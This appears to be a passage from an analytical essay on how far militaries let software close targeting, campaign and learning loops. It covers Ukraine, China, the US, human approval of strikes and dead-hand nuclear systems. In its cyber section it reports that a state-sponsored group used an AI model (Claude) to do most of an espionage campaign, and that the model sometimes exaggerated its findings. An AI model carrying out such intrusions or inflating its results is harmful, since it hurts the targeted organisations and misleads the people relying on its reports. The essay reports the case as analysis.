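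Hegseth's largest move of the year was to announce Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, a four-star headquarters that is to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Hegseth had learned from Ukraine that no single type of drone wins wars, and that an army needs a system built to adapt. The command is supposed to create a faster learning loop, run by people. It is meant to combine buying equipment with using it, so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can change a design together in short cycles.

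Most of the command does not exist yet. An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the deadline for "initial operational capability", the point at which a new organisation can begin its work. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new unified command, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

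The services have started to build their own components. Two days after Hegseth's speech, Demarest (2026) reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that the Army had created an autonomy command. Each of the other services is to set up a component too, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo's milestones concern careers, legal powers and a commander's nomination. Meeting them would make it easier to field autonomous weapons in large numbers but wouldn't change who approves a strike.

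### Ukraine

Ukraine has automated the last seconds of an attack because of jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by a video link, which often breaks in the final few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link never recovers.

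Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit uses about 1.3 drones per hit instead of nearly seven. A military can get this improvement while a person still picks the target.

Like a homing missile, a drone of this kind steers itself without closing the engagement loop, so any feedback has to come from elsewhere. A second drone often films the strike, and under a Ukrainian government scheme, units earn points for hits that officials confirm on video and spend them on more drones. Confirmed results therefore affect where equipment goes, which is part of what a campaign loop does, but officials check the footage and officers command the units. The scheme also gives units a reason to chase whatever earns the most points, which is a risk with any count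 of targets.

Ukraine's greatest advantage is its combat data. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about two million hours of footage by the end of 2024, its founder Oleksandr Dmitriev told Reuters. In early 2026 Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, opened a secure "dataroom" with Palantir where companies can train models on data from the front. A developer can train a model on last month's footage, send the new version to a brigade and receive footage of how it performed.

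This is the closest any state is known to have come to a closed learning loop based on real combat. Engineers still choose the data, train the model and decide when to release it, so the loop isn't fully closed. Their sample is also biased, because drones that lost their link early leave less footage than drones that kept it. An archive may therefore have the least footage of the conditions in which the software most needs to improve.

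Software also helps Ukrainian commanders with larger decisions. Mishra and colleagues credit Palantir's MetaConstellation with helping Ukraine strike Russian positions during the liberation of Kherson. The software combined commercial satellite images with classified intelligence into a picture of the battlefield, and people planned the strikes.

### China

The best public evidence of what the Chinese military wants comes from its own purchase notices. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Their research centre, CSET at Georgetown University, gathered the notices before they went offline.

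Several requests describe parts of a loop. One was for software to match intelligence from different sources by target location, and another was for a fast, reliable network to link reconnaissance with supporting fire. A third was for simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne assets over distances of more than 200 miles. One system was to support deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, with "online feedback" from simulation. Many other requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines.

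These requests don't show that anyone delivered the systems. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapon. They had no access to classified documents and did not count requests by task. They also withheld references to individual notices because the material was sensitive, so outsiders can't easily check their reading. Because the study largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles for later work, it can't show how many autonomous weapons the PLA wants.

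One Chinese product comes closer to a complete loop than anything in those notices. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes a video that the state-owned arms company Norinco showed at the 2024 Zhuhai air show. According to the video, Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System sent out drones during a PLA exercise and used their live data to model the battlefield. It then tracked targets, planned strikes, passed firing information to units and carried out follow-up strikes. Almost everything except the commands to fire was reportedly autonomous.

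If the video is accurate, a person still interrupted the attack loop at its most important point, but the system closed part of a campaign loop by selecting where to send drones and using what they saw to shape its next plan. The evidence, though, is a manufacturer's sales video about a rehearsed exercise in which neither the enemy's jamming nor the damage was real.

Retired general Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace people in the kill chain. Norinco's video advertises that people give the order to fire, so it doesn't support his claim about China, but it doesn't refute the claim either, because China might keep its more autonomous weapons secret.

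Chinese researchers are also working on the "kill web". CNA (2026), an American research organisation that has studied this literature, defines a kill web as a collection of kill chains that offers several routes to the same effect. If a chain needs one radar, one command post and one missile launcher, then three radars, two command posts and four launchers give 24 routes to a target. If the enemy destroys one radar, 16 remain. The software needs feedback to detect the loss before it can choose another route.

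The published designs are still at the research stage. *An Intelligent Design Method of Kill-web*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Suzhou University of Science and Technology, describes a group of language-model agents that read a scenario, fill in missing elements, work out a scheme and assess its effectiveness. Because the method is for designing kill webs, the last step appears to assess a plan rather than the damage from a strike. *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, by Zou, Ding and colleagues, uses "closed loop" to mean a system that perceives, decides and executes. The team, which includes two researchers from the Chengdu institute that designs Chinese fighter aircraft, tested the system with GPT and DeepSeek models, but only in simulation.

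In March 2026, a team led by Bo Huang at China's National University of Defense Technology described a staff agent for battalion commanders in *Command Control and Simulation*. The agent combines language models with live battlefield reports to show commanders where the main dangers are and what they still don't know. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the team tested it in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service.

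The article compares a command team's speed with and without the agent's help, and reports that the team acted 43% faster with it. The headline instead claims that the agent outperformed human commanders by 43% in decision speed. It is also unclear whether "43% faster" means that the team's pace rose by 43%, which would cut a ten-minute decision to about seven minutes, or that the time fell by 43%, which would cut it to under six. The figure comes from one type of scenario and five experts, and it measures only speed, not the quality of the decisions.

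CW Pakistan also reports that the agent recalled important data with over 90% accuracy under simulated jamming, and that the PLA has built it into a command platform. "Deployed" may therefore mean only that the agent is available on that platform, not that it has been used in combat. Either way, it is decision support, because the agent informs commanders and they give the orders.

An earlier Chinese project gave a program full command, but only inside a laboratory. The South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had built a "virtual commander" with supreme authority in large computer war games. The program learned from repeated simulated wars. The researchers confined it to the laboratory because they saw risks as well as potential in military AI.

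China's learning loops seem to run mostly on simulated wars of this kind, because the PLA has little recent combat to learn from. Simulation can provide millions of battles with perfect damage reports, but the simulated enemy behaves as the programmers expected. Some Chinese firms look to other countries' wars for data. Chinese military commentators cited by Defense One say that U-Tenet's planning model, Tianji, can take in live data from the war in Ukraine. But such data would show how Russian and Ukrainian forces fight, which may be of limited use in a naval war over Taiwan.

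### Cyber operations

Software can close a loop more easily in a computer network than on a battlefield. The result of an action usually comes back within seconds, through the same connection, and the next action needs no aircraft or ammunition.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations. China rejected the accusation. By Anthropic's estimate, AI performed 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude's output sometimes contained exaggerated findings, so the operators had to check it.

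The models have improved a great deal since then. The case is mainly evidence that a state-sponsored group will let software choose most of its own next steps when feedback is quick and a mistake has minor consequences. But the software stole files and did not direct troops or weapons, and spying isn't a use of armed force.

### Which loops are closed, and where

Dozens of countries have closed the engagement loop, nearly always to defend against missiles, rockets and shells. For attacks on land, publicly documented weapons include some that choose targets, such as Russia's V2U, and some that steer themselves, such as Ukraine's guided drones. Neither type is known to assess its own strike and then choose the next one.

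No state is known to have closed a campaign loop in war. The United States has the most complete software in regular use, and people still approve the strikes. China has shown more automation in a single system, according to its manufacturer, Norinco, but only in an exercise. If Norinco's account is right, the first part of the campaign loop to close was the movement of reconnaissance drones, which attracts much less scrutiny than the decision to fire.

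Ukraine is ahead on the learning loop because the war gives it a constant supply of real results and a pressing reason to use them. The United States is creating a command to copy Ukraine's speed of adaptation, and China appears to rely on simulation. In all three countries, as far as outsiders can tell, engineers still decide what goes into the next version of a system.

These judgements are best supported for missile defence, where the weapons are old and their makers describe them openly, and least supported for campaign software. Park and colleagues, one of whom works at South Korea's defence ministry, found that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature other countries' planning systems are. A state could also close a campaign loop without buying anything new, by letting its existing software act on recommendations that an officer used to approve. Satellite images and purchase notices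 would not reveal that change.

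## Does a human approval step keep people in control?

Governments usually answer worries about military AI by promising that a person will approve each strike. If the promise holds, the campaign loop stays open. But a person can approve a strike without really deciding on it. The easiest factor to measure is how much time they have to review each strike.

### The arithmetic of approval

In an eight-hour shift, an officer can approve 1,440 targets at 20 seconds each, but can get through only 48 if each one takes ten minutes of independent checks. The table shows the same calculation for the roughly 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran.

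| Time per target | Targets per officer in a shift | Shifts needed for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,440 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 125 |
| 4 hours | 2 | 500 |

A rich state that approves targets in seconds does so mostly by choice, because it could staff a ten-minute review of each target even on the busiest day of a large air campaign. The 21 extra officers needed would roughly double the XVIII Airborne Corps's Maven targeting staff of 20, but the total would still be far smaller than the 2,000 people the same work once took.

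A real check requires enough time, information that didn't come from the software, the competence to interpret it, and the freedom to refuse. On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and doubted that someone supervising several systems at once could spot a mistake soon enough to stop it.

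Independent evidence matters most when several people approve the same target. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a checker with independent evidence catches 80% of the errors. Ten wrong targets remain. A second, equally good checker with another independent source of evidence would reduce them to two. But if the second checker reads the same file as the first, most of the ten will look as convincing as they did to the first, and the second approval will add little.

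The best-known allegation that people approved strikes in seconds concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham, for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the article, the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

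The Israeli military denied this account. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the military's records.

If the officers' account is right, the check could not have caught the errors that mattered. At a 10% error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and confirming that a target was male would have cleared almost none of the men among them. One officer could review the whole list in 26 eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds a name, or in about 770 shifts at ten minutes a name. The Lemkin Institute, an anti-genocide advocacy group, argues that a twenty-second assessment falls short of what the law of war requires. But a longer look at the same entry would have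 helped little unless the officer had other evidence about the person.

### Why people defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that usually pointed out important events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, compared with 97% for students without it.

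Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest test in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. So a short familiarisation course might make an approver worse at the job. But the participants were members of the public who faced no danger and answered to no superior, and the test predates today's models.

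American officers seem to be warier, at least in surveys. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed students at two American war colleges and found that their trust in AI weapons depended on how the systems were built, how well they performed and who oversaw them. But his surveys measure attitudes, and officers who express distrust in a classroom may still accept a system's recommendation when they are tired and have 200 more to review.

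Whether an analyst should defer to the software depends on how accurate it is. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. An analyst who always deferred to that version would have been wrong about 40% of the time instead of 16%. Those figures are old, and the same analyst would do better on average by deferring to software that was right 95% of the time. But as software improves, its errors also become harder to catch. If 99 in 100 recommendations are sound, an officer may approve dozens in a row without seeing a bad one, and so get little practice at recognising them.

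*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that standard evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use the models under time pressure and in a hierarchy, where operators may fix on the first answer they see or gradually lose their own skills. It adds that developers tune many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference.

Patriot missile crews faced these problems in 2003, long before language models. On the night of 22 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's friend-or-foe signal was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were the target, and fired, killing both airmen. Eleven days later, Patriot batteries tracked an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre's *Army of None* recounts that an officer ordered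 the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and launched, shooting down an American F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

Both shots hit friendly aircraft because the computer had misread its radar data, although the crew had approved only the first. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a low rate of false alarms was dangerous, as it is whenever targets are rare.

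### What investigators have found about Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, killed at least 157 people, 123 of them children, according to Airwars (2026). Airwars tracks civilian casualties and has identified the victims by name. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so nearly everything known about AI's part in the strike comes from unnamed officials and people close to the inquiry.

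Their accounts agree that the error began in records that people maintained. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws largely on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images had for years shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some intelligence analysts noticed, but the main targeting database still labelled the site as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff missed an analyst's note about the changes and that the military's systems did not share data.

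The accounts differ on how much the software contributed. Former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said in March that the compound had probably been on a list that American staff compiled over decades (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

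Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the internal review, that Maven played a larger part. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's account, Maven took in the outdated record and recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but that was his own assessment and not a finding.

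Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry than Albergotti's and spoke six months later, so their account deserves more weight. It supports only the conclusion that Maven passed on a mistake people had made and that some of its users did not question it enough. How much difference the recommendation made is still unknown. If Petraeus is right that a person decided, the approval step was in place at Minab and did not catch the error.

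Other people could have caught the error. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the command's civilian harm specialists had not assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported a cut from ten people to one.

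Even if that one specialist had only reviewed targets, the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day would have left about 85 seconds for each. Ten specialists would have had about 14 minutes per target, which might have been enough at Minab to compare two satellite photographs.

Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and review targets more thoroughly before a strike. These changes address the need for independent evidence, but Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong label will remain unless somebody acts on the warning.

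### People fail too, and can exercise control earlier

People can also misread good data and make a terrible decision. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members expected an attack by an Iranian fighter and told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them. He fired, and all 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655 died. The Navy's investigators thought that stress and expectation had distorted how the crew read their screens.

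More trust in the machine's altitude reading might have saved the airliner, but the Tornado might have survived if people had trusted the machine's classification less. A general rule to defer to software, or to overrule it, would therefore have failed in one of the two cases. Both crews had minutes at most, and neither could quickly check its belief against a separate source.

Many officers argue that control should come from what commanders decide well before the moment of firing: what a system may attack, where and for how long. A commander might allow a drone to attack only air-defence radars, inside one uninhabited valley, between two and four in the morning, with no more than six shots. Nobody approves the individual attacks, so the engagement loop is closed if the drone assesses its own results. But even if its classifier fails completely, it can make at most six mistakes, in a place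 where few civilians are likely to be. Having an officer approve 1,440 targets in a shift sets no comparable limit on the damage.

This is a strong argument for weapons such as Phalanx, which operate over open sea for short periods. It is weaker for a bombing campaign across a country's cities, where planners set the limits using the same intelligence they use to choose targets. The database placed the Minab school inside a military compound, so a rule that allowed attacks only on military compounds would have permitted the strike. A time limit on the intelligence might have stopped it. If target records expired after, say, 90 days without a fresh check, the school's label would have lapsed years before the war.

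Early limits also depend on leaders who keep them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for deeper planning before attacks, including live maps of where civilians were. According to current and former national security staff, the administration also broadened the categories of permitted targets and let lower-level commanders authorise lethal force. Officials could make all these changes and still truthfully say that a person approved every strike.

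Control was also weak after a mistake. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that no rule required the Pentagon to pause or commission an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Within a week of the Minab strike, analysts had finished the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By mid-July, commanders had still not ordered the standard third stage, an intelligence review to help establish what had gone wrong, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Without that review, the people approving later targets can't learn from the mistake.

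### When approval really opens the loop

An approval step opens the loop when the approver's own judgement, based on separate evidence, could change what happens next. If the same strikes would go ahead whoever was at the screen, the loop is still closed in practice. For example, an officer might refuse, more or less at random, 2% of the orders from the agent that corrects 80% of a measured drone shortage in each cycle. The correction would fall only to 78.4%, and the force would behave almost exactly as it would without the officer.

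The refusal rate alone can't show whether the approval step is a real check. An officer who refuses 2% of recommendations may be careless, or may be catching every error made by very good software. A better test is to insert mistakes on purpose, as airport security agencies do when they show luggage screeners images of fake weapons. Suppose examiners mix 50 false targets into 1,000 recommendations, with a safeguard that prevents any attack on them. An officer who rejects 45 of the false targets is filtering out errors, while one who rejects only two is in effect letting the software choose the targets. The test would have to run at wartime speed, with a commander waiting for the list.

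Approvers also control only the decisions that reach them. An officer who can veto each strike but never sees the targets that the software ranked too low to show, or the forces it moved elsewhere, has little say over the direction of the campaign. To keep people in control, someone must also be able to change the software's priorities, ask for other options and stop the target list.

Whether an approval step keeps people in control can change within a day. If an officer's queue grows from 48 targets to 1,440 and nobody adds staff, the time to review each target falls from ten minutes to 20 seconds. The loop can then close without new software, a new policy or any decision to remove the human.

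## Why would a state close the loop, and must its rivals follow?

A loop can close by neglect when approvals pile up, but a government may also close it on purpose. The incentives cited most often are speed, jamming, numbers, a shortage of soldiers, fear of casualties, the survival of command after a nuclear attack, and commitment. Some of these are reasons to take crews out of machines, but not necessarily to take people out of decisions. A pilot in Nevada can fly a drone over another continent and still approve every shot. An incentive is a reason to close the loop only if remote control can't meet the same need.

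### Speed and jamming

Some attacks arrive faster than people can respond. If a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. A crew that needs 30 seconds to assess the track and agree to fire may stop the slower missile, but the faster one would hit before they could fire. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that countries have had automated air and missile defences for this reason since at least the 1980s.

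Few other military tasks leave so little time. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach its target and staff need another ten to approve the attack, removing the approval only cuts the total from 50 minutes to 40. If a missile can reach the target in two minutes, removing the approval cuts the total from 12 minutes to two, which could matter a great deal if the target is about to move. Speed is therefore a good reason to close the loop when the weapon is close and the target may soon move, but a weak reason for most of a campaign.

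*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that more autonomy makes drones less vulnerable to jamming and avoids the drawbacks of steering them through a cable. The best example is Ukraine's terminal guidance, but there the pilot marks the target before jamming breaks the link. Jamming justifies letting software choose the target only if the link fails before anyone has seen one, as it might far behind enemy lines. Without a link, though, a commander can't recall the drone if a ceasefire begins or new intelligence arrives.

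Jamming also makes a campaign loop harder to run. A drone can run its engagement loop on board, but software that moves forces around a front needs reports sent by many machines over the links that the enemy is jamming.

### Numbers, soldiers and casualties

Uncrewed aircraft can be much cheaper than crewed ones. The American company Kratos said it could build several hundred of its Valkyrie drones a year at $2 million to $5 million each, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). An air force could buy 16 to 40 of them for the price of one $80 million fighter.

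Someone has to direct all these drones. Scharre told Rodriguez that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers, a limit that may not apply to software coordinating 10,000 drones. Over three shifts a day, that force would need 30,000 pilots at one per drone, but only 600 supervisors at one per 50 drones. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, however, a supervisor has 12 seconds for each decision. Large numbers therefore strain the approval step, even if nobody intends to remove it.

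So far, cheap drones have been cost-effective without a closed loop. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Scharre says that most drones on the Ukrainian front are still remotely controlled and don't cooperate with each other. Coordinated swarms could do more, but 10,000 copies of one program may all make the same mistake at once, whereas 10,000 pilots who misjudged a situation would probably do so in different ways.

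A shortage of soldiers gives some states another reason to automate. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, largely because of the country's low birth rate. Machines can replace sentries, drivers and gunners, though they need mechanics and engineers. Replacing the people who approve strikes would save very few soldiers, since even a large air campaign needs only a few dozen approvers.

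Governments also fear the reaction at home when soldiers die. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons reduce this political risk and so make wars of aggression easier to start, even if the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would. The reduced risk that attracts governments is therefore also the main objection to the weapons. Suppose a state loses 300 soldiers in a war fought largely by machines, instead of 1,000. If the lower death toll leads it to fight four such wars instead of one, it loses 1,200. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that an enemy who can't inflict losses on the battlefield may turn to terrorism. They support their argument more with reasoning than with measurements, and remote control has much the same effect as autonomy. The United States bombed targets in Pakistan for years with drones whose pilots were in no danger, although people still made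 the decisions to fire.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

A different problem is how to keep command working when the people who would normally decide may be dead. Soviet leaders feared a "decapitating" strike, a nuclear attack that would kill them before they could order a response. Their engineers built Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to make sure the missiles would launch anyway. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to an obituary of one of its engineers in West Hawaii Today (2012).

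In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the American analyst Bruce Blair describes how the system works, based on what he learned from Russians who had designed and operated it. By his account, the general staff first sends a radio station near Moscow a message that contains part of the code for unlocking the missiles and allows the station to operate by itself. If devices there detect both nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff, the station assembles a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. Those rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for 30 minutes, broadcasting the order, and the nuclear missiles fire without help from local crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off for the Kamchatka peninsula.

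Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. Blair wrote that the station needed only a small team for "certain mechanical procedures". David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, called the officers in the bunker a "human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* and said they had criteria to apply before releasing the rockets. Several former Soviet officials told American researchers that an automatic trigger existed but would be switched on only in a crisis. General Andrian Danilevich told them that the Soviet Union had explored such systems but abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable, according to Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

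Viktor Surikov's testimony is especially useful because he and his staff designed the trigger, and he had little reason to play down his own work. In an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that two senior officials approved the design but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, apparently while chief of the general staff, rejected it on a trusted general's advice. The trigger "was never realized". If Surikov and Danilevich are right, the Soviet Union automated nearly everything around the decision to retaliate but left that decision to a few officers in a bunker.

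The Soviet Union may have built Perimeter to restrain its own leaders. In an interview published by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson explained that the leaders expected to have about ten minutes to decide whether a radar warning was an American attack or a flock of geese. Without Perimeter, they could lose the ability to retaliate if they waited. The system let them wait for proof, because the missiles would launch even if they died. Thompson thought that on balance this had made the world safer.

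The United States had the same fear but relied on people. It kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, and Blair reported that it gave some military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the government and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A state can therefore prepare to retaliate after a decapitating strike without a machine, as long as someone outside the capital can give the order.

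Perimeter is closer to an automatic tripwire than to a closed loop, because it doesn't react to the effects of its own missiles. That may be an advantage for making threats.

### Threats that nobody can call off

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how giving up control can help one side win a confrontation. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

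Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would be suicidal, and both sides know it, so the threat needs something else to make it believable. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". In his example, two mountaineers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. He can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where either of them might slip.

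Even a small risk of nuclear retaliation can deter a state. Suppose that a state would gain 10 from crossing a rival's red line and lose 1,000 if the rival answered with nuclear weapons. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of that answer is above 1%. The threat therefore fails if the state thinks a human leader would follow through 0.5% of the time, but works if it thinks a machine would fire 10% of the time. However, the machine might also fire by mistake. If the chance of that during the crisis is 1%, and its owner would also lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, then the owner loses 10 on average by switching it on, before counting any benefit from deterrence.

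Feedback weakens a threat of this kind, because an opponent may gamble on influencing a system that measures results and adjusts its actions. A state that wants to commit itself to a threat therefore has a reason to remove people from the decision, but not to close the loop.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and set a red line against NATO using missiles or strike aircraft on its forces. After everyone read a vague warning, some read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear strike and would make the final decision himself, while others read that a computer would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 percentage points compared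 with the human one. Strong opposition to crossing the red line was 20% among those who read the automated threat and 10.9% among those who read the human one.

The result for politicians was less clear. Schwartz and Horowitz showed both versions to 117 members of parliament, who were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated. On average, however, they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about what a computer would do.

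Much of the effect also came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without giving up any control. In the first experiment, an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not, raised the share who thought a nuclear strike likely from 35% to 56%.

The participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the order was real and the automatic system was on. A real government would have to persuade its enemy of this without revealing the code, and it would have a strong reason to bluff. If it says nothing, the system can't deter anyone. Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who got Perimeter working, later told Hoffman that keeping it secret had been utter stupidity.

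### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, want the United States to build, and announce, an AI system that would detect an attack, pick one of the responses the president had already approved, and direct it. Their argument in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* starts from the shrinking time for a decision. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15, while a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. As alternatives, they considered building forces that could survive a surprise attack, striking first on a warning, and putting Russia and China under the same time pressure.

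*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) adds an off switch and a safeguard to their earlier proposal. In peacetime, a new president goes through possible attacks with advisers and chooses a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode reminds the president of that choice. In automatic mode, it matches the attack to the closest scenario and authorises the response chosen for it. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy. This would be a visible commitment, like removing the steering wheel in Schelling's example, but the president could reverse it. As a safeguard, a person has to step in unless several algorithms of different design agree on what the sensors show.

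Suppose three algorithms each have a 1% chance of mistaking some unusual event for an attack. The chance that all three are wrong is one in a million if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as one in 100 if they share a weakness. They are likely to share one, because nobody has data from a real nuclear war and the designers would probably have to test all three on similar simulations.

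*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), the main published reply, disputes the premise. It points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over long distances than an ordinary long-range missile, which gives leaders more time, and that cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast have threatened Washington since the Cold War. O'Brien also expects the system's data to be worst when they matter most, because an enemy would feed it false signals before a war and destroy its sensors during one. The Soviet VRYAN program, which was supposed to estimate the risk of an American surprise attack, also suffered from bad data. Scharre told Rodriguez that its intelligence officers were rewarded for sending in reports, and that much of what they sent was bogus.

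O'Brien's alternatives are mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if the government has been destroyed. The submarines are the biggest problem for Lowther and McGiffin's argument. As long as some are at sea and an enemy can't find them, the United States can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so a six-minute warning doesn't force anyone to decide in six minutes. The case for a dead hand is stronger for a country with few missiles, no secure submarines and a vulnerable capital.

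### The security dilemma

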